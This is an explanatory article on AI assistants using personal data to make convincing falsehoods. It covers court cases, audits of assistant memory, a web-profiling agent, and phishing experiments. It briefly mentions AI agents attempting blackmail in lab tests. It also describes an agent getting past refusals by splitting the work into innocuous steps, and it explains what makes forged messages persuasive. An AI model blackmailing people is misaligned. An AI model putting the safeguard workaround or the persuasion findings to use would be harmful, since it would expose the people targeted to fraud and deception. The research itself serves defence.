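# Personalized fabrication by AI systems with access to detailed user data

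## What personalized fabrication is

Personalized fabrication means making false material that people believe, or that influences them, because it uses true details about a particular person. The material can be a text message, photograph, voice recording, witness statement or news story. People did this long before computers. A forger who knew a family's nicknames, for example, could write more convincing letters than one who didn't. AI reduces the labor involved, because an assistant that can write the falsehood may already have access to years of someone's messages, photos and appointments.

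Suppose an employee skips a shift and wants his manager to believe that he was at the hospital with his father. Any chatbot can write a plausible excuse, but an assistant that can read his mailbox can write a better one. It can find a real appointment from two weeks earlier, with the names of the ward and the doctor, and copy the apologetic tone he uses with this manager. Every detail the manager might check is then true except the date. Data uplift is the extra success the excuse gains from the mailbox, compared with what the same model could achieve using only public information. Much of the disagreement about how serious the problem is is about how large this uplift is.

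Personalized fabrication has three stages. First, a person or system obtains true details. Then a person or model generates false material around them. Finally, the material reaches its audience, the person, institution or AI system that must believe it for the fabrication to work. A failure at any stage can stop it. An employee's false excuse, for example, may fail because the assistant has no access to the mailbox, the model refuses to write the excuse, or the manager calls the hospital ward to check. AI doesn't have to do all of the work. A person may supply the details from memory and write the text themselves, and use a model only to produce a face and a voice.

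### The systems involved

A language model is a program that has learned from a very large body of text to predict what text comes next. Developers train it further to follow instructions, and most people use the result as an assistant such as OpenAI's ChatGPT. When a user types a request, the model processes it together with any other text the surrounding software supplies, and generates an answer piece by piece. The model has usually learned little about private individuals in training, so most of the information it can use about a person comes from that accompanying text. It produces true and false statements by the same process, and can state an invented fact as fluently as a real one. Presenting an invented fact as real is called hallucination.

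A model by itself retains nothing between conversations. Long-term memory is information about a user that an assistant keeps and reuses across conversations. The software stores notes or past chats, selects those that look relevant, and adds them to the model's input in later conversations. A connector lets the assistant read or act in another service, such as a mailbox or a photo library. Someone's personal history is everything a system can read about their life through memory and connectors, plus what it infers from that material.

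Memory and connectors matter mostly for obtaining details, and the model for generating the material. An agent is an AI system that takes actions with tools, such as searching, sending or publishing, rather than only answering. It works in a loop in which the model chooses an action, the software carries it out, and the model receives the result as new text and chooses again. An agent with the right permissions could in principle go through all three stages without a person copying anything between windows.

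### Four roles

Four roles are enough to describe most cases. The data subject is the person whose details go into the material. The asker wants the falsehood and starts the work. This is normally a human, but an agent acting without instructions, or an intruder who has taken control of an agent, can also fill the role. The depicted person is whoever the material shows or describes as having said or done something. The audience is whoever the falsehood is meant to convince. One person may hold several roles, and the main forms of personalized fabrication differ in which roles the same person holds.

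| Form | Data subject | Asker | Depicted person | Audience |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| False alibi | The asker | A person under suspicion | The asker | Investigators, and perhaps later a court |
| Framing material | Usually the victim | Someone who wants the victim blamed | The victim | Police, an employer, a family, the public |
| Tailored disinformation | The reader | Someone who wants to influence the reader | A public figure, some other person, or nobody | The reader |

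A false alibi is invented support for a claim that someone was elsewhere, or did not do what others suspect. The assistant builds it from details of the user's own life. Privacy rules do little to prevent this, because people have a right to their own data and an assistant that reads it at their request is working as intended. The false alibi harms investigators and anyone who suffers when an investigation goes wrong.

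Framing material is invented evidence that an innocent person said or did something wrong. Here the asker needs someone else's details. A former partner or colleague may already know them, but others must get into the victim's accounts or rely on public information. Limits on access to personal data are therefore more effective against this form. The victim may not know about the material until the audience acts on it.

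Tailored disinformation is deliberately false content adapted to the traits or situation of the person who will read it, so the data subject is also the audience. The content may depict someone else, such as a politician the reader has never met, or no one, as in a false claim about a vaccine. True details help an alibi survive checking, but in tailored disinformation they help the writer choose the worry or loyalty most likely to move this reader, who may never check the claim. An experiment on one form of fabrication is therefore weak evidence about another. For example, even if personalized political messages shifted few opinions, a false alibi made from someone's real calendar might still convince a detective.

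### Neighboring concepts

Generic disinformation is also false, but its author sends the same thing to everybody. A rough test is whether removing the details about a particular person would make the falsehood less convincing. A fake message from a bank would be much less convincing without its mention of the reader's actual mortgage application, while a fake report of a bank collapse has no such details to remove.

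Like personalized fabrication, blackmail with true secrets often begins with someone going through private messages. AI agents have attempted this kind of blackmail in laboratory tests. It needs no fabrication, because the target gives in to the threat that a real secret will be revealed. Blackmail and personalized fabrication overlap when a blackmailer threatens to publish an invented recording, since the threat then depends on whether other people would believe it.

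Honest persuasion can be just as personal as tailored disinformation, but its content is true. A doctor who knows that a patient wants to see a grandchild grow up may mention the grandchild when arguing for an operation, without saying anything false. The distinction is not always clear, because a writer can arrange true statements so that they leave a false impression. The definition used here excludes that practice unless the material also asserts something false. The practice can do as much damage as a lie, but including it would extend the definition to much of ordinary advertising and advocacy.

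A model can also produce a falsehood about a real person without anyone intending it. This is not personalized fabrication, which requires that a person or agent set out to produce the invented content. That person or agent need not intend to deceive anyone, and two court rulings from September 2026 show why this distinction matters.

### A dead man's statement in Arizona

Gabriel Horcasitas shot and killed Christopher Pelkey during a road rage confrontation in 2021, and a jury convicted him of manslaughter. Ten people spoke in support of Pelkey at the sentencing hearing, according to NPR's *After an Arizona man was shot* (2025). They were followed by a video of Pelkey that his sister, Stacey Wales, had made with AI from his picture and a profile of his voice, along with some genuine footage. The figure in the video introduced itself as "a version of Chris Pelkey recreated through AI" and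 later forgave Horcasitas. Wales wrote the script herself and meant it to sway the judge, she told Gault (2026) in *Her AI-Generated Video Swayed the Judge*. CBS News, in *Sentence tossed after man killed in 2021 "speaks" in AI video*, called this probably the first such use of AI in American courts.

Judge Todd Lang said from the bench, "I loved that AI." *AI Victim Video Voids Arizona Manslaughter Sentence* (2026), from the news site Bot Mutiny, reported that Lang called the message genuine and spoke of Pelkey's "obvious forgiveness." He then imposed ten and a half years, the longest term available to him. The prosecution had asked for nine years and the defense for seven.

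On September 30, 2026, the Arizona Court of Appeals upheld the conviction in *State v. Horcasitas* but vacated the sentence. According to Mealey's *Admissibility Of AI Video Of Homicide Victim At Issue In Arizona Appeal* (2026), the state and the victim's family had argued that the video was plainly the sister's work and no different from others that courts see at sentencing. The state added that Pelkey and his sister had been close, and that the message matched a statement he had written, which his brother read at the hearing. The three judges were not persuaded, and compared the video with photographs in an earlier case, *State v. Rose*, that showed a murdered police officer's children at his graveside. Those photographs came close to being too prejudicial, but they recorded a real event, whereas the panel wrote that the AI video "does not reflect actual events."

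The court did not object to the genuine footage. In *AI gave manslaughter victim a voice but made his killer's sentencing unfair*, the technology lawyer Brown (2026) explained that the court objected to presenting the sister's imagined statements as if they came directly from the victim. The opening disclosure did not help, because the figure also described the video as "a true representation" of who Pelkey was. The panel wrote, "No disclaimer could cure that error."

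The case meets most of the definition. Pelkey was both the data subject and the person depicted, and because he was dead, he could neither consent nor correct anything. His sister was the asker and the judge was the audience. The case lacks concealment, since nobody in the courtroom thought Pelkey had recorded the message. If believability meant only that people take a file for authentic, the video would not qualify, but the definition also covers effect. The judge treated the forgiveness as Pelkey's own, and the likeness seems to have encouraged him to. Someone who wanted to reserve the term for deceit could reasonably leave the case out. "Fabrication" is a harsh word for what a grieving sister did openly, but here it describes the material and does not assign blame.

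Wales's plans for the new hearing show how narrow the objection was. She told Gault that she is prepared to read the same script aloud, which she believes is lawful, and the same judge will pass sentence. The statement will differ only in that it won't use the borrowed face and voice.

The case is weak evidence of how strongly such material works. The panel conceded that the record does not show precisely how the video affected the sentence, though it had "no question" that it played a role. The direction of the effect is also puzzling, because the figure preached forgiveness and Lang gave the maximum sentence even though he remarked that he had not heard it ask for that. Wales says that Lang talked for about half an hour and mentioned the video once, while Bot Mutiny found several references to it in the remarks that the panel quoted. Maura Grossman, a professor at the University of Waterloo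 who studies AI in legal cases, had told NPR in 2025 that she saw no major legal or ethical issue, partly because the video went before a judge and not a jury. That reasoning has not held up, since the panel concluded that the video influenced the judge.

### Invented witnesses in New Mexico

Stephen Aarons, a defense lawyer in Santa Fe, took on the appeal of Oscar Sandoval, whom a jury had convicted of murdering the mother of his children. Aarons gave ChatGPT a computer-generated transcript of the trial and other case materials. He told the New Mexico Supreme Court in August 2026 that he had expected "a bulletproof summary." Scarcella (2026) reported in *ChatGPT invented fake police testimony in murder appeal* that the brief he filed contained police testimony and witnesses that the model had made up. Aarons had not checked it. In September the court held him in contempt and fined him $5,000.

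The court's order, as Bot Mutiny described it in *NM Supreme Court Holds Lawyer in Contempt Over ChatGPT Brief* (2026), lists four "wholly fabricated witnesses" in the brief, two of them police officers. It separately lists three people to whom the brief attributed false testimony, some about threats from Sandoval and some about the shooter's clothing and appearance.

All three stages took place here. True details about a real case went into the model, false material came out, and that material reached a court. The true details probably also made the inventions harder to spot, since a made-up officer looks less strange in a brief that gets the defendant and the crime right. But nobody had asked for false testimony, and its content suggests that nobody wanted it. A lawyer trying to free his client would be unlikely to invent a witness's account of being threatened by that client. The case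 is therefore an error and not personalized fabrication, even though the three people now on record with words they never said suffered a harm close to that of being framed.

Courts can punish unintentional and deliberate fabrication alike. In a ruling on made-up case citations, reported in Arizona Mirror's *Arizona Court of Appeals*, Judge Brian Furuya refused "to accept a defense of lack of ill intent," because it would excuse reckless indifference to the truth. The distinction still matters for prevention. Comparing the brief with the transcript would have caught Aarons's mistakes, and he had good reason to want them caught. A deliberate fabricator wants to avoid detection and can choose falsehoods that the available records do not contradict. Cases like Aarons's also give deliberate fabricators an excuse, since they can blame the model if the falsehoods are discovered.

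## What AI assistants know about their users

Stephen Aarons chose which case materials to give ChatGPT. Someone who turns on an assistant's memory and connectors grants access once, in a settings menu, and the assistant can then search years of mail, photos and old conversations whenever they seem relevant to a request. The data uplift from this access depends on what anyone could already find on the open web.

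### Mail, photos and past chats

Google launched Personal Intelligence in January 2026 as a beta for paying subscribers in the United States. It lets the Gemini assistant use a person's Gmail, Google Photos, YouTube and Search data. In *Gemini introduces Personal Intelligence*, Woodward (2026) described using it while in line at a tire shop. Gemini found the family's road trips to Oklahoma in Google Photos and suggested tires suited to them. It then read the van's license plate number from a photograph and used Gmail to help identify the exact version of the van. Nobody had recorded any of this information to help with buying tires.

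Gemini 3 can take in about a million tokens (words or pieces of words) at once, but one person's mail and photos can exceed that by orders of magnitude. *Building Personal Intelligence* (Venkatachary, 2026) explained that the model therefore searches the data, and the software selects and condenses the results to fit. To find restaurants near the hotel on a user's upcoming trip, the model looks for the booking and the flight time in recent mail, then for past reservations that indicate what the user likes. The same kind of search would find details for the employee who wants a convincing hospital excuse.

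A mailbox also holds messages from other people, but its owner decides whether to connect it to an assistant. Once it is connected, a former partner's messages and a colleague's travel plans become searchable along with the owner's own messages. Someone preparing material to frame a person could use them.

Personal Intelligence is off by default, and users choose which apps to connect. In March, Google extended it to free users in the United States, including in the Chrome browser and in AI Mode, the chat version of Google Search (*Bringing the power of Personal Intelligence to more people*, 2026). In April, Google opened it to subscribers in most other countries, but not yet in the European Economic Area, Switzerland or the UK (Thurrott, *Google Delivers Personal Intelligence in Gemini (Mostly) Worldwide*). 9to5Google (2026) reported that by June the spoken version of Gemini could also use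 past chats and some connected apps.

Google says it does not train Gemini directly on anyone's inbox or photo library. Woodward said it does train on data such as prompts and responses, after taking steps to filter or obscure personal data. Venkatachary's list is longer and includes the "summaries, excerpts and inferences" that help answer a prompt, so a passage from an email could reach the training data even if the whole mailbox does not. This is mostly a general privacy concern, because an assistant used for fabrication can get its details from the live mailbox, whatever Google trains on.

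ChatGPT can draw on a similar range of user data. OpenAI's *How does “Reference saved memories” work?* distinguishes saved memories, such as a name or dietary preference the user has asked ChatGPT to keep, from information in past chats. According to OpenAI, memory can also draw on uploaded files and connected apps such as Gmail, depending on the user's plan and region. Users can also connect Google Calendar and Drive, and if memory is on, OpenAI may use eligible information from these services to personalize ChatGPT. Information from a connected app can therefore affect later conversations as well as the response to the request that prompted the search.

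ChatGPT's recall is also improving. A background process that OpenAI calls "dreaming" picks out useful information from a user's chat history. According to Windows Report's *OpenAI Upgrades ChatGPT Memory With Smarter Recall and Better Personalization*, OpenAI measured a rise in factual recall from 67.9% in 2025 to 82.8% in 2026.

*FORGETMENOT* (Jarin, Le and Markopoulou, 2026) reports that Anthropic's Claude and Microsoft's Copilot also have long-term memory, which is on unless the user opts out. The study was going to include Meta AI as well, but Meta removed the feature during the research.

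### An audit of five assistants

Jarin and colleagues tested what ChatGPT, Gemini, Copilot, Claude and the companion chatbot Replika retain about their users. They invented two people and gave each 83 personal attributes, ranging from phone numbers to diagnoses. They chose unusual values so that a correct answer would probably come from the account's memory and not from a guess. Using free accounts, they held conversations in which the invented users mentioned these attributes while getting help with everyday tasks such as emails and budgets. In one set of conversations, the users never asked the assistant to remember anything. The audit took about 3,800 sessions in June and July 2026.

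To see what had gone into saved memory, the researchers deleted the chat histories. They then looked at the memory page that the assistant shows its user, asked the assistant a general question about what it remembered, and asked about each attribute separately. The table gives their results for the ordinary conversations. The first three columns of figures are percentages of the 83 attributes, and the last two are percentages of the answers to direct questions.

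| Assistant | Stored | Shown on memory page | Revealed by specific questions | Correct answers, saved memory kept | Correct answers, everything deleted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 81 | 40 | 71 | 35 | 27 |
| Replika | 59 | 39 | 48 | 26 | 13 |
| Copilot | 40 | 0 | 35 | 25 | 24 |
| Gemini | 34 | 0 | 30 | 10 | 0 |
| Claude | 31 | 25 | 25 | 10 | 1 |

An attribute counts as stored if any of the three checks found it at least once. ChatGPT stored 81% of attributes by this measure, but a direct question got the right value only about a third of the time. Claude stored the least overall but kept every financial attribute.

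Jarin and colleagues summarize the gap between visible and actual memory as about 20%, which their detailed results show is a difference in percentage points. Specific questions revealed 21.2 points more of the 83 attributes than the memory page showed, and 19.0 points more than the general question did. On average, the page showed about 21% of the attributes and specific questions revealed about 42%, so a user who checked the page would have seen about half of what the assistant could produce. The assistants differed widely, with Claude's page showing as many attributes as specific questions revealed, while Gemini and Copilot showed none.

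Gemini's zero may be out of date. In November 2026 Google began rolling out a page that sorts what Gemini remembers into background, relationships, work, interests and preferences, and lets the user edit or delete entries. Google's support page says only adult subscribers in the United States can use it, but *Google rolls out Gemini Memory summary to let you see and edit* (Keverenge, 2026) reports that it worked on a free account abroad. The audit took place before the page existed, so it is unknown whether the page shows everything that specific questions would reveal.

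The effect of deletion varied by assistant. The researchers deleted both the saved memories and the chats, waited 48 hours and asked again. Claude and Gemini revealed almost nothing in reply to direct questions. ChatGPT's leakage rate fell only from 35% to 27%, and it still returned details such as a history of ulcerative colitis and an estrangement from the user's parents. Copilot's rate hardly changed. Jarin and colleagues conclude that deletion substantially reduces leakage, which fits Claude's results but not this one for Copilot. On a second set of accounts, however, Copilot's rate dropped from 33% to 2%. With only two invented people in the study, it is hard to tell a real difference from an accident of timing.

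The second set of accounts tested what assistants store when people paste in emails and notes to be summarized or rewritten. Such text often contains phrases like "remember this." After the researchers pasted in text with such phrases, Copilot's stored share rose from 40% to 65% and Claude's from 31% to 47%. Claude had stored no identifiers, such as phone numbers and legal names, from the ordinary conversations, but it stored half of those in the pasted text. An assistant can therefore build a personal history from material that its user supplied for an unrelated task.

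Stored details can also leave the account. Jarin and colleagues tested this with Gemini, the only one of the five assistants that would send an email by itself in their experiments. They counted a leak when the received email contained an attribute that nobody had mentioned in that session. The leakage rate was 31.9%, and 59 of the 83 attributes leaked at least once, including a home address, relatives' names and a mother's maiden name. An outsider could use such details without entering the account. The test used adversarial or accidental triggers and accounts filled with pasted text, so it shows that such leaks are possible but not how often ordinary email causes them.

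### Traits nobody stated

A model can also work out facts that no record contains. *Profiling for Pennies* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a blog post by someone who waits at an intersection to make a hook turn, complains about the price of "34d" and remembers watching *Twin Peaks* after school. The hook turn suggests Melbourne, the bra size suggests a woman, and the television series suggests an age of 45 to 50.

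This kind of reasoning goes wrong easily, even when every record is accurate. Woodward gave the example of a parent who appears in hundreds of photos at a golf course because their son loves golf. Gemini might conclude that the parent loves it. Venkatachary listed similar problems from Google's testing. The model may infer that a user likes heavy metal from concert tickets the user bought for a brother, or suggest an anniversary dinner with a partner the user has left. It also tends to treat a confirmation email as proof that something happened, and can miss a later cancellation. A call to the restaurant would disprove a false alibi based on a canceled dinner reservation.

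Models also invent traits without evidence. *The Personalization Mirage* (Sun, Zhang and Sheng, 2026) measured how often this happens, using 150 personas, each with a profile of 15 attributes. Twelve models received three facts about each persona, typically an occupation and a hobby or two, and then performed six tasks for that persona, such as choosing a birthday gift, writing a letter of recommendation and describing the person's apartment.

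Another model broke the results into 143,616 claims about the personas and sorted them into four groups. A grounded claim repeats a revealed fact, and a reasonable claim goes one common-sense step further. A stereotyped claim relies on what people in that job or group are supposedly like, and a fabricated claim has no basis. Sun and colleagues call the last two groups over-inference. A human labeled 400 of the claims without seeing the model's labels and agreed with the model on whether a claim was over-inference in 95% of cases.

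On average, 41.6% of a model's claims were over-inferences, and most of these were fabricated rather than stereotyped. Rates ranged from 35.1% for Gemini 3.1 Pro to 48.7% for the small open model Qwen3-8B. They varied more by task than by model. Over-inferences made up 27.0% of claims about gifts, where a model could work from a stated hobby, and 57.8% of claims about apartments, where it had almost nothing to work from.

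The 41.6% measures unsupported claims made under pressure to produce something personal, so Sun and colleagues go too far when they write that, from the user's perspective, nearly half of what a personalized model "knows" was never communicated. A request to describe an apartment the model has never seen requires it to make things up, and a letter of recommendation is supposed to mention achievements. When the researchers asked the models only to list what they could infer from the three facts, the judging model rated just 0.7% to 4.6% of the inferences incorrect. An assistant connected to a mailbox also has far more than three facts to draw on. Some of the unsupported claims may have been true, because the judging model counted a claim as over-inference even if it matched the persona's hidden profile.

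Personal details make a fabricated witness statement or a letter in a relative's name more convincing, so a request for one encourages a model to include them. If the model runs out of real details, it may invent others and state them just as confidently. A reader who knows the person could notice the invented details.

Invented details may also persist. In a small pilot, Sun and colleagues had models update a stored profile over eight rounds of conversation. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 began with three facts and ended with an average of 125 inferred attributes. It kept "urban professional lifestyle" in one persona's profile even after the persona described visiting a big city for the first time. The pilot used only two personas, and its instructions told the models to retain earlier entries, which partly explains the growth. But none of the models withdrew an inference in response to a contradiction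 in a later round.

### What an agent can find about a stranger

An agent with no access to private accounts can still learn a good deal about a user. *Web-Browsing LLMs Can Access Social Media Profiles and Infer User Demographics* (2025) found that models with web access could profile social media users from only a username or a link. Chen and colleagues built an agent that starts from a person's full name and main affiliation. It searches the web, reads the most promising pages, examines their pictures, and uses each new fact to plan the next search. It also combines facts from separate sources to draw conclusions that no single source contains.

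The researchers first tested the agent on 30 computer scientists who had agreed to take part. Running on Gemini 2.5 Pro, it collected about 96 facts per person, and human checkers found 93% of them correct. It took about 21 minutes per person and cost less than $3. Running on the older GPT-4o, it found about 70 facts in five minutes with nearly the same accuracy. Human experts took 18 minutes and found only about 15 facts, but made no mistakes. Someone using a typical Gemini profile would be relying on six or seven false facts without knowing which they were.

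Computer scientists are easy targets because universities and conferences publish so much about them. Another study therefore used 30 volunteers of varied ages and occupations, who checked the results themselves. The agent, now using GPT-4.1, found about 68 facts per person, and the volunteers confirmed 92% as accurate. The same model had scored only 79% with the computer scientists, perhaps because people can confirm things about themselves that an outside checker can't. About half the volunteers were scholars, and Chen and colleagues treat the results as a likely upper bound on what people expose. But all three models are old by the standards of late 2026, and a newer one would probably find more.

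Safeguards made little difference in the researchers' agent, which ran on Gemini 2.5 Pro and refused only one in thirty requests for a profile. Google's own research agent, running on the same model, refused every request. The gap probably arises because the researchers' agent divides the work into small steps, such as scoring a search result, that look harmless individually.

Most of what the agent found concerned people's achievements, careers and online accounts, but it sometimes found more intimate details. One volunteer had posted reviews of expensive restaurants and location-tagged photos, including some from cafes near work in one city and weekend outings in another. The agent used these to work out the volunteer's weekly commute, family home's location and rough level of wealth, and the volunteer confirmed all of it.

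Public details also made content more appealing to the people they described. In blind comparisons, the volunteers preferred post titles written using the agent's profile of them to titles written with no knowledge of them 87% of the time. The test measured appeal rather than belief, and each title was shown only to the volunteer it was written for. Still, the result suggests that much of the work of tailoring disinformation to a person can be done without access to their email.

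Public sources are much less useful for a false alibi. They may show where someone works and which city they visit on weekends, but they rarely include the time of a father's hospital appointment or how an employee apologizes to a particular manager. Access to private data therefore makes the most difference when the audience can check a falsehood against specific dates or knows how the person writes.

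These studies do not measure how much access to a user's private data adds to personalized fabrication. Jarin and colleagues used invented people with private accounts, while Chen and colleagues used real people and public sources. Measuring the effect would require testing the same people, model and false story with and without access to the mailbox.

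## Why personal detail makes a falsehood believable

A mailbox is useful to a forger because people often treat private knowledge as proof. A bank may ask a caller for his mother's maiden name before discussing his account. A grandmother may stop worrying about an unfamiliar number once the caller mentions her dog by name. Neither detail is relevant to what the caller wants, but the listener assumes few other people know it. That assumption is becoming less reliable. In the audit by Jarin and colleagues, for example, Gemini leaked a mother's maiden name, among other details, by email.

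Police and courts also treat detail as a sign of truth, since a suspect who can describe an unpublished detail of a crime seems to have been there. In *The Substance of False Confessions*, Garrett (2010) examined confessions by people who later turned out to be innocent, and could obtain trial or pretrial records for 38 of them. In 36 of those cases, police reported that the suspect had given specific details of how the crime happened, often including facts that supposedly only the rapist or murderer could have known. None of the 38 had been at the scene, so they must have learned the details some other way. Garrett calls it contamination when a suspect learns details of the crime during the interrogation.

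Garrett's follow-up, *Contaminated Confessions Revisited*, added 26 false confessions, all but two of which contained details that matched the crime scene. In nine of the cases, courts convicted defendants whom DNA tests had already excluded. Garrett suggests that contaminated confessions may seem especially credible because they are so detailed. His cases all come from known errors, so they can't show how often a detailed confession is false. But in these cases the audience knew that the suspect had the detail and misjudged who else could have supplied it, a mistake that personalized fabrication can exploit.

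### How much a detail should count

Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a belief in the light of evidence, makes the mistake precise. For a message that contains some private detail, it can be written as

odds after reading = odds before reading × (chance that a genuine source would include the detail ÷ chance that a forger would)

The odds are the chance that the message is genuine divided by the chance that it is forged. The fraction in brackets, called the likelihood ratio, measures how much the detail changes those odds.

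Suppose a woman gets a text from an unknown number, apparently from her brother, that names the hospital ward where their father is staying. As an illustration, say that before she reads the ward's name, she thinks the text is as likely to be genuine as forged, and that her brother would name the ward 50% of the time, while a stranger would guess it 1% of the time. The correct name is then 50 times as likely to appear in a genuine text as in a forged one, so she should be about 98% sure that the text is genuine.

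If the forger can instead read her brother's mailbox and would name the ward as often as her brother would, the ratio is 0.5 divided by 0.5, or 1, and her belief should stay at 50%. The text is the same in both cases, so she can't tell from it which case she is in. If she doesn't know about the mailbox, she will still be 98% sure, and the forger gains because she underestimates what forgers can know.

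A little suspicion helps less than one might hope. If she allows a one-in-ten chance that a forger would have access to the mailbox, the ratio falls from 50 to about 8.5, and she should still be 89% sure the text is from her brother. But the same suspicion greatly reduces the value of further details. Suppose the text also names the doctor, with the same chances as before. Treating the two names as independent evidence would mean multiplying 50 by 50, which would make her almost certain. But a forger with the mailbox has both names, so the combined ratio is only about 10 and her belief should rise two points, to 91%. No number of details from that mailbox can push the ratio above 10, because on her assumption one forger in ten could supply them all as readily as her brother could.

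The formula also shows why a wrong detail makes a text much less believable. Suppose her brother would name the wrong ward 2% of the time by mistake, and a forger without access to the mailbox would do so 40% of the time by guessing. The ratio is then 0.05, and her belief should drop from 50% to about 5%. With these figures, a text that named no ward would lower it only to about 45%. A forger who lacks the data is therefore usually safer being vague than guessing.

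Suppose an employee gives his manager a false alibi, saying he missed work to visit his father in hospital. The manager knows who sent the excuse and doubts only whether it is true. The name of the father's ward should count for little, with or without AI, because the employee would know it even if he were lying. A detail he could have only if he had been at the hospital that day should count for more. An AI assistant mainly saves him the work of remembering the details and keeping them consistent.

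### Four levels of workplace detail

Real readers don't calculate ratios, so experiments are needed to show how they respond. Most of the relevant experiments use phishing, in which a message is made to look trustworthy so that its reader will open a link or give up a password. Spear phishing targets a particular person. In *Engineered Persuasion*, Francia, Hansen and colleagues (2026) varied how much the writer of a spear phishing email knew about its reader.

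They recruited 180 working adults in the United States through an online panel. Each participant supplied a name, employer, job title and responsibilities, along with a coworker's first name and a project they shared. OpenAI's GPT-4o then wrote eight emails for each person, two at each of four levels of detail. Participants knew that all the emails were simulated phishing. They rated how convincing each one was from 0 to 100 and chose whether they would open the link, investigate, delete the email or report it. The model failed to return four emails, which left 1,436 ratings.

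| Level | Details given to the model | Average convincingness | Would open the link |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Employer | 56.6 | 31.9% |
| 2 | Level 1, plus name and job title | 59.5 | 36.4% |
| 3 | Level 2, plus responsibilities | 60.7 | 36.3% |
| 4 | Level 3, plus coworker and shared project | 64.3 | 43.0% |

If the levels are treated as equal steps, each step made the emails 2.40 points more convincing and raised the odds of intending to click by 28%. But the steps were not equal, and only Level 4 clearly increased the intention to click compared with Level 1, with odds 2.29 times as high. The full rise in convincingness, about 7.6 points, is modest compared with the ratings' standard deviation of about 30.

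A stranger can often find someone's employer and job title online, but a mailbox would also reveal coworkers and projects. The 6.6-percentage-point rise in intention to click from Level 2 to Level 4 therefore roughly indicates the data uplift for this one kind of message.

How the model used the coworker's name seems to have mattered a lot. It never wrote as the coworker, but in 300 of the 358 emails at Level 4, another named person mentioned the coworker. Participants said they would click on 47.3% of these. The published percentages imply that they would have clicked on 12 of the other 58, or about 21%, which is less than at Level 1. The model decided which form each email took, so this isn't a fair test, but the whole gain at Level 4 came from emails in which one person appeared to know another.

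More detail also changed what people would have done with the emails they would not click on. They would have investigated about half of these at every level, but the share they would have reported fell from 37% at Level 1 to 28% at Level 4, while the share they would have deleted rose from 14% to 20%. Deleting a phishing email protects the employee who received it but doesn't warn colleagues who received similar ones.

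### Contextual fit

Contextual fit is how well the details in a message match what its reader knows of the people, routines and channels involved. Francia and colleagues asked participants to explain what was and wasn't convincing about their highest-rated and lowest-rated emails. Of 329 comments about personal details, 109 (33%) were negative. One participant rejected an email that asked for lesson plans because "I don't do lesson plans." Another said they had no events coordination team. Others complained of vagueness, such as an email that mentioned a conference but gave no specifics.

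GPT-4o had accurate information about these people's jobs and probably guessed the rest. Sun and colleagues measured this kind of guessing in other models. Accurate details don't make a bad guess convincing, because a real colleague of the reader would be unlikely to make it.

Comments about the choice of channel were the most one-sided, with 58 of 62 negative. Participants expected some requests to come by phone or through Microsoft Teams, and an invitation to coffee to come by call or text. The requested action also drew mostly negative comments (123 of 161), especially when an email asked for passwords or sensitive documents. Tone could help or hurt, depending on whether it matched how people wrote at that workplace.

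These comments suggest that access to a mailbox would help a forger most by revealing a team's routines. A stranger may find a coworker's name on a staff page, but without reading the team's messages, it is much harder to learn which requests the team makes by email and which it makes in person.

The survey has serious limits as evidence of deception. It didn't measure real clicks, and it included no genuine emails, so it can't show whether added detail made people worse at telling real emails from fake ones. Participants had also typed in the coworker's name a few minutes earlier, so its appearance in an email was no evidence that the email was genuine. Their ratings therefore reflect how convincing the emails seemed, not whether participants believed them. A newer model than GPT-4o would probably also make fewer of the mistakes that participants noticed.

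People's explanations of their own judgments can be unreliable, so experiments that deliberately mismatch messages and readers are useful. *Prosocial Persuasion at Scale* (Caffier, Stavrova and Kleinberg, 2026) reports two, with 658 and 642 participants in the United States. Each participant read six short posts asking for donations to cancer charities, three written by GPT-4.5 and three by people. Some posts were generic, some matched the reader's age group, sex, politics and religiosity, and others matched the opposite profile. For example, an older, religious, right-leaning man might see an appeal written for a young, nonreligious, left-leaning woman.

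Posts written by GPT-4.5 were less persuasive with mismatched tailoring than with none. In the second experiment, readers rated the generic posts an average of 4.94 out of 7 for persuasiveness, the correctly tailored posts 4.93 and the mismatched posts 4.55. Mismatched posts also got a worse balance of likes and dislikes. The pattern was the same in the first experiment, with no significant benefit from correct tailoring on either measure. Mismatched tailoring did not clearly hurt posts by human writers, perhaps because people tailored their posts less heavily.

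Donations followed a different pattern. Participants could keep a ten-cent bonus or give some of it away. In the second experiment, correctly tailored posts received 13.7% of the bonus on average, generic posts 11.1% and mismatched posts 11.0%. Caffier and colleagues write that false personalization consistently reduced donations in the first experiment, but their pairwise tests found no significant gap between mismatched and generic posts in either experiment, whether a model or a person had written them. The sums were tiny, and broad categories such as "older" and "religious" are much less detailed than the contents of a mailbox. Experiments on political persuasion have also found mixed effects from this kind of tailoring.

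### Clicks in real inboxes

Czybik, Kouam and colleagues (2026), in *A Large-Scale Study of Personalized Phishing using Large Language Models*, measured how 7,741 employees of TU Braunschweig, a German university, responded to phishing emails sent as part of its security training. Software searched the web for each employee's email address, and small models running on the researchers' own hardware turned the first five results into a profile, chose a sender and wrote the email. Each email cost about three cents. The researchers reviewed the emails and removed four, but did not improve the rest.

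Employees clicked on 10.0% of the AI-personalized emails, compared with 4.1% of generic emails that used a human-written password scam and 3.7% of generic survey invitations written by a model. A phishing researcher also wrote personalized emails to 100 employees, spending five minutes on research and two on writing for each. The click rate for those emails was 24.2%.

The benefit of personalization is probably smaller than these figures suggest. Czybik and colleagues report that it multiplied the click rate by 2.74, but that number includes emails the researcher wrote by hand. BIFOLD's *AI Goes Phishing*, a summary from the Berlin institute where two of them work, gives a factor of 2.4 for the AI emails. In both calculations, most of the generic emails went to employees for whom the search had found no information, and those employees clicked less often. Among employees with public information,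 32 of the 547 generic emails that arrived led to a click, or 5.9%. For AI-personalized emails that arrived, the rate was 10.4%, slightly above the published 10.0%, which also counts emails that never arrived. On this fairer comparison, personalization multiplied the click rate by about 1.8.

Even that factor may not be due to personal detail alone. The personalized emails were mostly about academic matters such as conferences and collaborations, while the generic ones were about a password or a survey. Some employees may have found a conference more interesting.

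More information did not bring more clicks. Employees with short or medium profiles clicked on 12.7% and 12.1% of the personalized emails, but those with the longest profiles clicked on only 6.3%. Czybik and colleagues think the models paraphrased long profiles and lost the concrete details. Their measurements support this only weakly, since the emails kept a median of 17% of the wording from the longest profiles and 18% from the others. Contextual fit may also explain the lower click rate. A professor with a long public record knows the conferences and people in her field, so an email that mentions them gives her more chances to notice a mistake. She may also give less weight to details that anyone could look up.

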